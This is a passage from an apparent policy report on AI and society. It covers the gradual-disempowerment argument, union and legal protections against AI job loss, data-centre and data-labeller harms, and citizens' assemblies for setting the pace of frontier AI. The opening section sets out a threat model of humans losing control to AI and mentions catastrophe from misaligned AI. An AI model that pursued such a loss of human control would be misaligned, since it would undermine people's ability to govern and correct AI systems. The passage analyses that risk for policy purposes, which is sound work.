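### The gradual disempowerment argument

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, connect jobs and power in a single argument. They think people could permanently lose control of their societies without any AI system trying to seize it. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and some degree of consent. This dependence is part of the reason that institutions serve people at all. The argument then runs as follows:

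1. AI becomes a cheaper or better alternative to people in most roles, including making decisions and producing culture.
2. Companies and governments adopt it because those that hold back fall behind their competitors.
3. Institutions need people less, so workers and citizens lose leverage over them.
4. Losses in one area cause losses in others. Companies that grow richer can influence laws and public opinion, for example, and favourable laws make them richer still.
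5. People eventually lack the means to reverse the process.

A government that gets most of its revenue from taxing wages has a financial reason to keep people healthy, educated and in work. If most of its revenue came from a few companies' AI systems, that reason would weaken, and a general strike would put less pressure on it.

The main objection is that this process would take power from most people but not from everyone. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes posted online, points out that somebody would still own the companies, so income that used to go to workers would go to owners. It argues that presidents and heads of AI companies would have every reason to keep control, could ask truthful AI advisers how to do it, and would be unlikely to lose it unless their AI systems were misaligned. Its guess is that everyone losing power to well-aligned AI is roughly a tenth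 as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

The notes also suggest that giving everyone an AI system to represent their political interests could fix many problems with oversight. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* replies that such representatives would help only a little, because states and corporations pursue their own goals as well as those of individual people.

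The objection is persuasive about the final step of the argument, and it means that a small elite gaining control is more likely than humanity losing control altogether. But it does not change what matters most to a dismissed clerk, who has lost the ability to bargain either way.

Another objection, from the philosopher Petr Jedlička in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), is that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that slides towards disaster with hardly any opposition. People who expect to lose their jobs may organise, strike or vote for governments that promise to prevent the losses. *What is Work For?* (2026), which sorts workers by what they value in a job, offers modest evidence of such a reaction. In two of its groups, people who believed more strongly that AI would take their job also favoured redistribution somewhat more. But a survey can't show whether the belief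 caused the support for redistribution, or whether either would lead to action.

Resistance is more effective before AI has replaced most of the workers. If the 300 workers in the invented call centre strike before the AI agent arrives, nobody answers the phones. Once the agent has replaced 240 of them, a strike by the other 60 stops only the hardest calls. The notes on gradual disempowerment suggest that people can respond to the problem as it emerges, but workers who wait for clear evidence of displacement may already have lost much of their power to respond.

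### What unions have won

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), which represents American screenwriters, won rules on AI after a long strike in 2023. According to WGA's *Know Your Rights*, studios can't require a writer to use AI software, and must disclose when material they give writers came from AI. AI-generated text also doesn't count as literary material or as a source when the studio decides pay and credit. Without this rule, a studio could generate a bad screenplay, hire a writer to fix it and pay only the lower fee for a rewrite. The contract requires the studio to treat that writer as the first author. The guild removed one of the financial reasons for replacing writers without having to prove that AI would destroy any particular number of jobs.

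The guild's 2026 contract keeps those terms and requires companies to notify the guild in writing if they license writers' work to train a commercial AI system. The guild can ask to discuss the licence, including payment, according to WGA's summary of the deal, which mentions no right to refuse. Infobae's *Los guionistas de Hollywood ratificaron el contrato de cuatro años* (2026) reports that the studios made no commitment to pay writers for this use.

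Other unions have negotiated different kinds of protection:

- Film and television actors won a bargaining process that starts when a producer wants a synthetic performer in a role that a person would otherwise play, according to Mondaq's *AI Stays At Center Stage At Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks*. The producer must bargain, but that is weaker than needing the union's consent.
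- Staff at CBS News 24/7, a streaming news service, won advance notice of new generative AI systems and a duty on the network to bargain over AI's effects. Anyone laid off because of AI gets 1.5 times the normal severance pay. The 60 members had held a one-day walkout earlier in the dispute, as TheWrap's *CBS News 24/7 Union Ratifies Contract With AI Guardrails* reports.
- Seven workers at a bookshop in Washington, D.C., have a contract under which AI may enhance their work but can't replace or displace human labour (Labor Heritage Foundation's *Book Workers Ratify New Contract With Artificial Intelligence Protection Clause*).

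The bookshop's clause is the strictest of these, perhaps because the employer gave up little by agreeing to it. A bookshop has few jobs that AI could take over soon, while a news service can already automate part of its work. The CBS terms make replacement more expensive but don't forbid it. For instance, if a worker's normal severance is $20,000, a layoff due to AI costs the network $30,000. The extra $10,000 might delay the purchase of a system that saves $15,000 a year, but probably wouldn't prevent it.

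### What the law adds

Most workers have no union contract on AI, so their protection depends on the law. In Germany, employees can elect a works council, which represents the whole workforce, including people who aren't in a union. The employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor people's behaviour or performance, and an arbitration board decides if they can't agree. But in 2024, a Hamburg court rejected a works council's attempt to stop staff from using ChatGPT through their own accounts, because the employer couldn't see the data and so wasn't monitoring anyone. A works council can also demand negotiations over compensation for large-scale redundancies, but it has no general veto over the redundancies themselves.

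The EU's AI Act requires less. Its duty to inform workers about high-risk systems, now postponed, doesn't oblige an employer to change anything.

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, goes further for people who find work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo. It forbids platforms from dismissing workers by algorithm alone, tracking them off duty or predicting who will join a union. According to Human Rights Watch, platforms must also inform and consult workers' representatives before they introduce or substantially change the systems that manage workers. Workers can demand that a person review significant decisions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*.

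If the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the directive also presumes that the person is an employee, and the platform has to prove otherwise (The Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026)). Couriers no longer need to see inside the software to make their case, which helps them because the company has most of the evidence.

EU members had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), a Hungarian report. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and some countries already had laws that covered part of the directive. The EU has about 43 million platform workers. Those in countries without the new rules generally can't enforce the directive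 against a private company. The European Commission can take late governments to the EU's Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for delays over a different directive.

A national law implementing the EU directive on platform work could also make some workers worse off. Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) quotes Silvia Rainone of the European Trade Union Institute, who saw a serious risk that the Czech government would use the directive to weaken labour law in other sectors.

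California took a narrower approach with SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 and which takes effect on 1 July 2027. Employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If they rely on one "primarily", a person must corroborate the decision using the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files. But National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* points out that the law doesn't define "primarily", so employers and workers will probably fight over its meaning in court.

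Suppose software reports that a worker is often absent. The employer can't use the report as grounds for dismissal if the reviewer finds that the worker was on protected leave, but the dismissal can go ahead if the reviewer confirms the absences and the worker had no such protection. The law therefore controls how employers reach decisions, but doesn't affect how many people they dismiss or how demanding their targets are.

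Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025. *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025) reports that he objected to requiring businesses to disclose even harmless tools and to limiting the use of customer ratings. The new law no longer requires employers to give notice before using a system, and it leaves out gig workers, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’*. Gig workers are among the people most likely to be managed by an algorithm.

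Newsom also signed SB 951, which adds to what California employers must disclose in the 60 days' notice they already give of large layoffs. From January 2027, if AI or other automation is a substantial cause of the layoffs, the notice must identify the jobs affected, the functions the employer is automating and the type of technology. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* explains that the state will publish summaries. The notices could therefore supply the first indicator in the table of harms.

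The count will be too low, though. A mass layoff is one that affects at least 50 people within 30 days at a site that has employed 75 or more, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills*. A company could lay off 40 clerks in January and another 40 in March without reaching that threshold. Employers also report the cause themselves, and some may prefer to blame falling sales.

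These measures differ in who can set them in motion and what they can prevent.

| Measure | Who or what triggers it | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Writers' contract | The guild, which can take a claim to arbitration | Compulsory use of AI, and lower pay for reworking an AI draft |
| Actors' contract | A producer's plan to use a synthetic performer in a human role | Replacing the performer without bargaining |
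| CBS News 24/7 contract | A new AI system, or a layoff due to AI | Introducing a system without notice |
| German works council | The council | Monitoring technology, until the two sides agree or arbitrators decide |
| EU AI Act | An employer's plan to use a high-risk system on workers | Introducing the system in secret |
| Platform Work Directive | A worker or representative, once national law allows it | Dismissal by algorithm alone, and tracking off duty |
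| California's SB 947 | The labor commissioner, attorney general or local prosecutors | Discipline or dismissal by software alone |
| California's SB 951 | A large layoff due to automation | Nothing, but the public learns the reason |

None of them lets workers stop an employer from replacing most of them with AI. Only the bookshop's contract does that, for seven people.

### Data centres and their neighbours

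People who live near a data centre don't work for it, so they can't threaten to strike. They depend on planning and environmental officials, who often divide the project into separate questions.

One example is the dispute over Colossus, a data centre that xAI opened in south-west Memphis in 2024, near Boxtown, a historically Black neighbourhood that already had heavy industry. The local grid couldn't immediately supply all the electricity xAI wanted, so the company brought in gas turbines. It ran them without air pollution permits, arguing that temporary turbines were exempt for their first 364 days. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal advocacy group, counted 35 turbines in aerial photographs.

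Residents filled a public hearing in April 2025 and described asthma and smog. In July the county health department granted a permit for 15 turbines, with limits on their emissions. By the time the official assessment covered air pollution, the turbines had been running for months. An air permit doesn't cover noise or the demand that cooling places on the city's drinking water aquifer. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal utility for the region, had decided separately in November 2024 to supply 150 megawatts. Each body could answer its own question correctly without anyone having to decide whether the neighbourhood could bear the combined burden. Officials in Chester had planned the same kind of separate assessment until residents objected.

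A pause on grid approvals, like the one in Texas, has more force than a hearing because a project that needs the grid can't run without a connection. But grid approvals deal with electricity, so they can protect other customers from shortages and perhaps higher bills, while someone else still has to address water and noise. A pause may even make on-site turbines more attractive to a developer in a hurry, which would shift the burden from the grid to the nearest houses. Residents gain most from a pause if officials use the time to assess these effects together.

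### The people who label the data

Many AI systems depend on workers who label examples or remove harmful material, often for outsourcing companies in poorer countries. In January 2023, Time magazine reported that one such company, Sama, had paid workers in Kenya between $1.32 and $2 an hour to label text for OpenAI. The text included descriptions of child sexual abuse and torture, and several workers told the magazine that reading it had caused them lasting psychological harm.

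OpenAI needed the labels to build a filter that would keep disturbing material away from ChatGPT's users. A risk register for the chatbot could therefore record a fall in harmful output but list no risks to the people who read and labelled the material. Testing the finished model wouldn't reveal their pay or health, so an assessor would have to follow the supply chain and ask about hours, wages, exposure to disturbing content and access to counselling.

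These workers have few of the powers in the table. The Platform Work Directive covers work done in the EU, and California's law covers employees of Californian employers. About 150 moderators and labellers voted to form a union in Nairobi in May 2023. But a technology company can move a contract to another supplier or country much more easily than a Hollywood studio can do without writers. The company that ultimately buys the labels has the money to improve conditions but usually doesn't employ the people who make them.

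### Bargaining power and outsiders

The record so far suggests that bargaining power changes decisions more than consultation does. OpenAI and Anthropic were free to ignore everything the public told them in their exercises on chatbot behaviour. The studios needed scripts, so they had to respond to the writers. Gig workers had no comparable leverage over California's legislature, and its law ended up not covering them.

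But organised groups may protect their own members at others' expense. The writers' 2026 contract won 90.4 percent of the 4,738 votes, according to TheWrap's *WGA Members Overwhelmingly Vote to Ratify New Studio Deal With 90.4% Approval*. The heads of the guild's Black writers' committee voted against it and warned colleagues that it would hurt more writers than it helped. Infobae includes their letter among complaints about health insurance. From July 2027, a writer will need to earn $53,773 a year to qualify for cover, up from $46,759, so one who earns $50,000 won't qualify unless they have saved enough credit from better years. The guild's reason was that its health plan had lost $122 million in two years and might have failed everyone, but the new threshold excludes only lower earners.

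When the guild's members approved their contract, the guild's own staff at its western branch had been on strike for two months over demands that included protection from AI. Low turnout is another reason for caution about who a union speaks for. *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (Dalton, 2026) reports that more than 90 percent of voting actors approved their contract, but only about 19 percent of eligible members voted.

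The Center for American Progress's *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* favours bargaining across an industry, partly because high union membership is sometimes not enough to protect workers. A sector-wide agreement would cover workers whose own employer has no union, and would stop companies from gaining an advantage by treating staff worse than their rivals. It might not help young people who never get hired, and it would still leave out customers.

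If the call centre's union had the power to block the agent and used it, 240 people would keep their jobs, but staff would miss 20 more urgent safety reports each year than the agent would. If the company installed the agent over the union's objections, the centre would miss fewer reports, but callers with strong accents would be in more danger. The company and the union could agree on jobs and severance pay without either side mentioning those callers. The callers would need a regulator, or their own place in the negotiations, to get the agent's failures with their accents fixed before it answered any calls.

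## Could citizens' assemblies set limits for the most powerful AI systems?

Unions have influence because employers need their members, but callers whose accents an AI agent misunderstands have little to bargain with. A citizens' assembly fills its seats by lottery, so people can take part without belonging to an organised group. Several countries have held assemblies on AI, and some advocates now want a global one to decide how fast companies may develop the most powerful models. No assembly has yet set a limit that a frontier developer had to obey.

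### How an assembly works

Most assemblies follow similar steps:

1. Organisers invite thousands of people at random. They then draw members by lottery from those who accept, balancing the group by traits such as age, sex, region and education. This method is known as sortition.
2. Specialists, campaigners and people with direct experience present evidence, and members question them.
3. Members discuss the evidence in small groups, where facilitators keep a few confident speakers from taking over.
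4. Members draft recommendations and vote on them. Many assemblies adopt only those that win a large majority.
5. The authority that commissioned the assembly replies. In Belgium's German-speaking region, which has a permanent citizens' council, parliament must debate the recommendations and give reasons for rejecting any of them.

The OECD had counted almost 600 such processes by November 2021, according to DemNext, an organisation that promotes them.

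Choosing members by lottery makes it hard to pack an assembly with supporters, but it can miss small groups. Suppose AI has replaced two million American clerks, who make up about 0.7 percent of the country's adults. The chance that a random draw of 100 adults includes none of them is 0.993¹⁰⁰, or about 50 percent. Organisers can reserve seats for clerks or call them as witnesses, but then somebody has to decide which groups deserve this.

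Whoever commissions a citizens' assembly usually writes its question too. In 2019, the French government asked 150 citizens how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 percent from their 1990 level by 2030. The citizens chose measures to meet a target the government had already set. An assembly that set limits for AI would need control over the target as well.

The choice of witnesses also matters, because members who hear only from AI developers will get a different picture than members who also hear from union officials and security specialists. Some assemblies have an oversight committee to check the balance of witnesses, and some let members call their own.

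### A global assembly on the pace of AI

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI developers to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow down until safety work and independent oversight could catch up. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the idea but did not help work out the details. Anthropic and OpenAI also promised independent evaluators the kind of access employees have.

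Eleven days later, the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, proposed that a citizens' assembly should set the pace of frontier AI development. The assembly would represent the whole world and be independent of AI companies and national governments. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, argue that companies can't simply agree to slow down, because each fears its rivals will keep going. The United States and China have the same fear about each other, and American companies and officials use the race with China as their main argument against binding rules at home.

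They compare the problem to a stag hunt, a situation in game theory where everyone does best by cooperating, but only if the others cooperate too. Hunters who stay together catch a stag, which feeds them all for days. If one leaves to catch a hare, that hunter gets a small but certain meal and the stag escapes. The table gives invented payoffs for an AI company with one rival.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
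|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 4 | 0 |
| Company races | 3 | 3 |

If *p* is the probability that the rival slows down, slowing down is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3. The company should slow down only if *p* is above 75 percent. If inspections raised its estimate of *p* from 60 to 90 percent, the company would do better to slow down, even if no one forced it to.

Landemore and Tang think this assurance requires both verification and a witness every side finds credible. The promised evaluators could help with verification. But the companies bring them in and write the risk thresholds they apply, so a rival company or government has little reason to trust their verdict. A global assembly would have no such tie to any company or country.

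The argument depends on the payoffs. If racing while the rival slows down were worth 5 instead of 3, the company would do better to race no matter what the rival did, and assurance would not help. Landemore and Tang reply that a temporary lead isn't worth a danger that could ruin everyone, including the leader. A government that considers the danger small won't accept this, so the experts' disagreement about the odds of catastrophe affects whether an assembly could work. An assembly could make a limit more legitimate, but it would still need inspectors to detect whether a company had secretly continued training.

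Landemore and Tang had made a similar proposal before. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, called for a global assembly alongside local ones. In August 2026, Landemore worried that there might not be enough time to start there. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, suggests three stages:

- Within months, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do, what it should never do and who should govern it. AI models would turn the answers into a draft "global constitution".
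- People would then discuss and revise the draft with one another online, with AI facilitators.
- Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a final global assembly. The United Nations (UN) would convene it, and its members could approve, change or replace the earlier text.

This plan would be fast, but the companies would own the channel the public used to decide how to restrain them. Landemore admits that chatbot users may not represent humanity. She also cites an investigation by The Economist that found that 25 leading models often expressed more extreme values than the average person in the 88 countries compared. She answers that early democratic constitutions excluded women, and later generations corrected them instead of discarding them. That is a reason to treat the first draft as provisional, but a poor reason to let it set a limit on the companies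 that had processed it.

In March 2024, Tang's ministry ran a smaller, faster process in Taiwan. It texted 200,000 people about online scams, many of which used AI to fake celebrities' endorsements. About 450 people, balanced to match the population, then met online. They supported making advertisers prove their identity and making platforms pay victims of scam advertisements from unverified sources. Parliament passed an anti-fraud law with similar duties that July. The harm was familiar and the government could regulate the platforms, advantages that a global assembly on frontier AI would lack.

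### What assemblies on AI have done

Belgium held its national panel on AI in 2024, during its rotating presidency of the Council of the EU. Agence Europe (2024) reported that organisers chose 60 people after sending 16,000 invitations. The panel met over three weekends, starting in February. Most people invited never took part, so a lottery could not remove every difference between people who were willing to attend and those who weren't.

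The Belgian Foreign Ministry writes that it chose AI as the theme and was entirely responsible for organising the panel. *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, by the contractor Missions Publiques, says the contractor designed the method, briefed the experts, ran the discussions and wrote the reports. Although there was an oversight committee, one organisation still handled both the evidence and the write-up.

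The members produced nine messages instead of a list of recommendations. *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit* (2024) summarises the first as saying that AI must help workers and not replace them. This message would cover the two million clerks whom most legal definitions of AI risk leave out. It doesn't specify what an employer may not do, so a regulator would have to turn it into a rule.

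Press Club Brussels reported a gap between the panel's concerns and the EU's AI Act, especially on deepfakes and AI's environmental effects. But EU negotiators had agreed the main terms of the Act in December 2023, before the panel first met, so the members could influence only what came later. In a speech to the panel, a vice-president of the European Commission congratulated them and hoped that politicians would learn to trust citizens more. Members couldn't tell from such praise which of their messages the EU would adopt.

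Other assemblies have varied widely in size and purpose:

- In the United States, 40 randomly selected residents met online over eight days in 2023 to discuss high-risk AI. Brookings describes this as the country's first national deliberative event on the subject.
- In Britain, members of the People's Panel on AI spent four days following the government's 2023 AI Safety Summit and questioning experts who had attended it. They met beside the summit and had no seat in it.
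- In French-speaking Switzerland, an assembly met in person for four full days in 2025 and wrote proposals for political authorities. The organiser, the EPFL AI Center, surveyed the region's residents beforehand. The centre is part of a university that does AI research, so it has expertise but also a stake in the subject.
- In the EU, about 150 people from all 27 member states have completed a three-month panel on democratic resilience. AI was one of several topics. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports that they made 23 recommendations, which the Commission said would inform its work.

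More American processes began in 2026. Rose lists a civic assembly in Snohomish and panels in Utah, which may provide evidence about local decisions.

Good assemblies are expensive. France's climate convention had a budget of about €5.4 million, or €36,000 for each of its 150 members. That is a lot to spend on advice a government can ignore, but much less than it costs to train a leading AI model.

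A cheaper exercise in Britain had a clearer effect. In 2025, the education department commissioned classroom discussions about generative AI, and more than 1,000 students took part over six weeks. Many stressed the importance of their relationships with teachers. Davies (2026), in *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, credits the project with changes to the government's standards for AI in schools. Davies works for Connected by Data, which ran the project, so an independent account would be better evidence. The department did have the power to change the standards itself, as Taiwan's government had the power to regulate platforms. By contrast, Belgium's panel addressed Europe's future with AI, and no single official had to act on its answer.

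### The Citizens' Track at the United Nations

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The United Nations (2026) describes the Dialogue as a platform for discussing cooperation and sharing good practice, so it cannot itself impose limits on developers.

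Campaigners wanted the public to have a formal place in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI. Davies and Colom (2025) had made the case nine months before the Dialogue in *The UN’s Global Dialogue on AI Must Give Citizens a Real Seat*, drawing on decades of climate meetings. At a roundtable in Geneva during the Dialogue, Connected by Data and its partners launched the Citizens' Track on AI, a coalition that aims to connect public discussions around the world to international decisions.

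The coalition wants to create "docking points". Davies's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* describes these as places where leaders must hear and consider evidence from public deliberation. For example, an assembly could help to set the agenda before a Dialogue, then present its findings in the main session. The coalition also wants someone to track how public input changed the discussion and report back to participants, who otherwise couldn't tell whether anyone used their work.

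The coalition plans three formats: short community conversations, longer community assemblies, and formal citizens' assemblies with more careful recruitment (Connected by Data's *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance*). The shorter formats can reach data labellers, older people and communities without internet access, whom a single global lottery might miss. They are less suitable for choosing a numerical limit on catastrophic risk, because that takes time and specialist evidence.

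So far the Citizens' Track on AI has mostly prepared for later participation. It published a white paper and, in September 2026, held workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies. It hopes to influence the 2027 AI summit in Geneva and the next Dialogue. The Track lists among its supporters the Global Citizens' Assembly, which recently chose 100 people by lottery for an assembly linked to the COP30 climate summit. They spent more than 40 hours learning about the subject. This shows that a global assembly can be run in practice, although governments could still ignore it.

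### Do participants learn, and can organisers steer them?

Introducing an interview with Tang in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, Frazier (2026) points out that polls give only a broad indication of how people would judge a particular proposal. Advocates of assemblies expect people to give better-informed answers after hearing evidence and opposing arguments.

Experiments on other subjects support the use of citizens' assemblies. In 2019, James Fishkin and colleagues at Stanford University brought 523 American voters to Texas for four days of discussion on immigration, health care and other divisive issues. Among Republicans, support for requiring undocumented immigrants to return home before applying to live in the country legally fell from 79 to 40 percent. Democrats became less supportive of some expensive social programmes. People in a control group, who did not attend, changed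 their views much less. At an earlier British event on crime, participants answered more factual questions correctly after the discussions.

Discussion can also make people more extreme. In 2005, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had about 60 people in Colorado discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in small groups. They grouped liberals from Boulder together and conservatives from Colorado Springs together. The liberal groups generally moved further left and the conservative groups further right.

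Assemblies try to prevent this with mixed groups, balanced evidence and facilitators. The last two may help even when everyone starts on the same side. In a Finnish experiment by Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä (2015), people hostile to immigration became more tolerant after a structured discussion, even when they talked only with each other.

A sceptic could see that result as evidence that organisers can push people towards the answer they prefer. James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson (2003) tested a related worry by giving people newspaper articles that framed campaign finance in different ways. The articles influenced readers' opinions, but the effect disappeared when people who had read different articles talked to each other. It persisted when everyone in the conversation had read the same one. Giving participants evidence framed in different ways therefore offers some protection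 against framing. It helps less when the question itself leaves out an option, because participants may not think to raise it.

The wording of the question matters for an assembly on the pace of AI. Asking "How quickly should companies develop more powerful models?" presupposes that they should, while asking "What must companies prove before they continue?" puts the burden of proof on them. Members should be able to change the question, and both sides should approve the list of witnesses. Even then, participants would face a harder task than in most of these experiments, because AI experts disagree about the dangers and the evidence for them.

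### Speed and secrecy

A citizens' assembly like Belgium's panel could not review each new model before release. The panel took about three months from its first meeting to its presentation. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days after announcing that the model had crossed its Critical threshold.

Advocates reply that an assembly should set limits before an emergency. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* proposes that members establish what officials may do in a crisis and judge afterwards whether the officials acted legitimately. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an advocate's blog post, adds that existing panels can reconvene quickly and that several could work on different problems at once. This largely answers the objection if the assembly sets limits on harm rather than on particular capabilities. A limit on the yearly chance of a major blackout would still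 apply to a new model, whereas a list of forbidden hacking skills could soon be out of date.

Secrecy is a harder problem. Members can set a limit without seeing dangerous technical details, but they need to know how dangerous a model is and what people would lose by delaying it. A developer might call inconvenient evidence confidential. If independent specialists inspect the secret material for the assembly, members should have a say in choosing them.

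### Who would have to obey?

OpenAI's Altman has said that the world should "accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology", which is in effect a claim about how much risk is tolerable. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. Members of a citizens' assembly wouldn't be elected either. They could claim to resemble the public, but voters couldn't remove them for a bad decision, which is a good reason to leave the final say with a legislature or a referendum. In Ireland, a citizens' assembly recommended changing the abortion law, and 66 percent of voters then agreed to lift the constitutional ban in a 2018 referendum.

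No such vote exists for the whole world. Landemore compares her proposed constitution to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court can enforce the Declaration, but governments and campaigners have cited it for decades. She accepts that many countries violate it daily. That kind of influence may be too slow to limit systems that improve from month to month.

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a stronger mechanism for the United States. A council of 100 randomly selected citizens would receive three months of training and serve for two years. They would choose three constitutions for AI models from proposals by companies, researchers and members of the public who had gathered 100,000 signatures. Companies could refuse to train their models on one of the three, but they would then be ineligible for certain federal contracts.

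Frazier's plan gives citizens real influence without a new criminal law or regulator, but others would still make some important choices. A federal agency would vet much of the training material, and the council would choose among texts that others had written. A constitution guides a model's behaviour, so the council would need a further power to limit how capable a model could become or how much risk its developer could take.

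An American council would have no authority over Chinese companies, and American companies might not be bound by a global assembly. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that his country "totally rejects" what he called a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). If a global assembly of 100 people were chosen in proportion to population, about 17 would come from China and only four from the United States, and American officials could easily use those numbers to dismiss its conclusions. Members from authoritarian countries also might not feel free to criticise their governments.

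Landemore replies that countries which refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research and favourable deals on chips. This threat could put pressure on countries that import their chips, but much less on the United States, whose companies design most of the leading ones. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, hope an assembly could instead create pressure by informing and mobilising millions of people. That pressure would work through elections and public opinion, so it would be weakest where people can't vote governments out.

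The record of global assemblies is discouraging. DemNext criticises an earlier one on climate for producing seven broad, one-sentence statements with hardly any identifiable concrete effect. One statement called for all governments to uphold the Paris Agreement, which most already claimed to do. In DemNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*, Claudia Chwalisz argues that local governments often make more practical progress, and cites more than 150 local examples of AI governance. But local assemblies can't replace an international limit, because a city that can decide whether its schools use facial recognition still can't stop a company elsewhere from training a dangerous model.

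Assemblies also depend on politicians who may lose interest in them. Geneva has cancelled an assembly, and in 2025 the German parliament's administration closed the unit that had run its assembly on nutrition. Neither case concerned AI, but an assembly on AI that threatened a profitable industry would probably face more opposition than one about food. The Citizens' Track wants the UN to make public participation a permanent part of its Dialogue, and Belgium's German-speaking region has already written its citizens' council into law. Such a law makes an assembly harder to drop quietly, though the parliament that passed it can repeal it.

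## How can public judgement and technical estimates be joined in one assessment?

A citizens' assembly can set a limit on risk, but it needs specialists to estimate whether an AI system would stay within that limit. American regulators have argued since the 1980s about how to connect these two tasks, mostly in disputes over chemicals and nuclear waste.

### The Red Book

By the early 1980s, critics were attacking federal decisions on saccharin, asbestos and other substances, and Congress wanted more reliable science behind them. The resulting study, the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), known as the Red Book, separated risk assessment from risk management.

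In one scheme, scientists identify a hazard, work out how harm rises with the dose, estimate how much of it people are exposed to, and combine the results. Officials then decide what to do, considering the cost and the alternatives.

The Red Book did not recommend a radical reorganisation to separate scientists from officials, because it identified the basic problem as missing data, which moving staff between offices would not fix. It also warned that separate offices could make it harder for assessors and regulators to interpret the estimates together. But it treated the final summary of a risk as a technical step that needed very little judgement, and federal agencies largely adopted that view.

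### What *Understanding Risk* changed

*Understanding Risk*, a 1996 report from the National Academies, argued that a technically sound assessment can still answer the wrong question. In 1994 the EPA finished a $6 million reassessment of dioxin, a toxic by-product of burning waste. It drew on about $1 billion of research but didn't settle how strongly dioxin causes cancer. Even if it had, people deciding on a new incinerator would also have needed to consider other chemicals, other illnesses, and whether the neighbourhood already had more than its share of pollution.

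The National Academies' alternative is the analytic-deliberative process, in which deliberation alternates with analysis, meaning factual work by methods that other experts can repeat:

1. Officials, specialists and affected people work out what the decision is, which options exist and which harms matter.
2. Analysts estimate those harms for each option.
3. The participants discuss the results. If they find a gap or a badly chosen question, they change the frame and the analysts go back to work.
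4. They summarise what they know, what is uncertain and where they disagree.
5. Whoever has the legal authority makes the decision.

The EPA tried something close to this in 1992 and 1993, when it invited interested groups to negotiate limits on the by-products of disinfecting drinking water. Chlorine kills microbes but leaves potentially harmful chemicals behind. Some negotiators wanted to consider other disinfectants, and the group realised that it knew too little about microbes in untreated water to compare the risks. It therefore proposed a provisional limit, a rule requiring large water suppliers to collect the missing data, and a date to reconsider. The discussion changed what the scientists would measure. But one interested party that had stayed out of the talks later persuaded the US Senate to override parts of the agreement.

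Most decisions do not need participation on this scale. The National Academies point out that few passengers understand aircraft engineering, yet the public has long trusted the institutions that oversee it. They recommend that agencies use the full process for disputes over novel hazards, fairness or basic values, and simpler procedures for other decisions.

A broad process can also fail to influence the decision. California spent years consulting widely on how to rank environmental risks, and participants persuaded the project to pay more attention to who bore them. Trade organisations objected to its emphasis on social effects such as anxiety, and the governor rejected its approach almost at once. The National Academies admit that many of their examples had not been carefully evaluated, and that there was no clear definition of success. The evidence for broad processes therefore consists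 of plausible cases and does not include a measured improvement in decisions.

### Mapping disagreement

*Understanding Risk* leaves open what to do when people have discussed the evidence and still disagree. Andy Stirling's multicriteria mapping, which dates from the late 1990s, is a way to record that disagreement in detail. The University of Sussex's *Multi Criteria Mapping* describes an interview or group session with four steps:

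1. Participants receive a list of core options, which they can redefine or extend.
2. They choose their own criteria for judging the options.
3. They give each option an optimistic and a pessimistic score under each criterion, and explain why.
4. They give each criterion a weight to show how much it matters to them.

Participants can return to an earlier step at any time. A person who thinks no gain in usefulness could justify violating someone's rights can refuse to trade one for the other, and the researchers record the refusal. According to the STEPS Centre, a research centre that promotes the method, the results are "maps" of how the ranking of options varies with people's views and assumptions. The researchers don't automatically average everyone's rankings into one.

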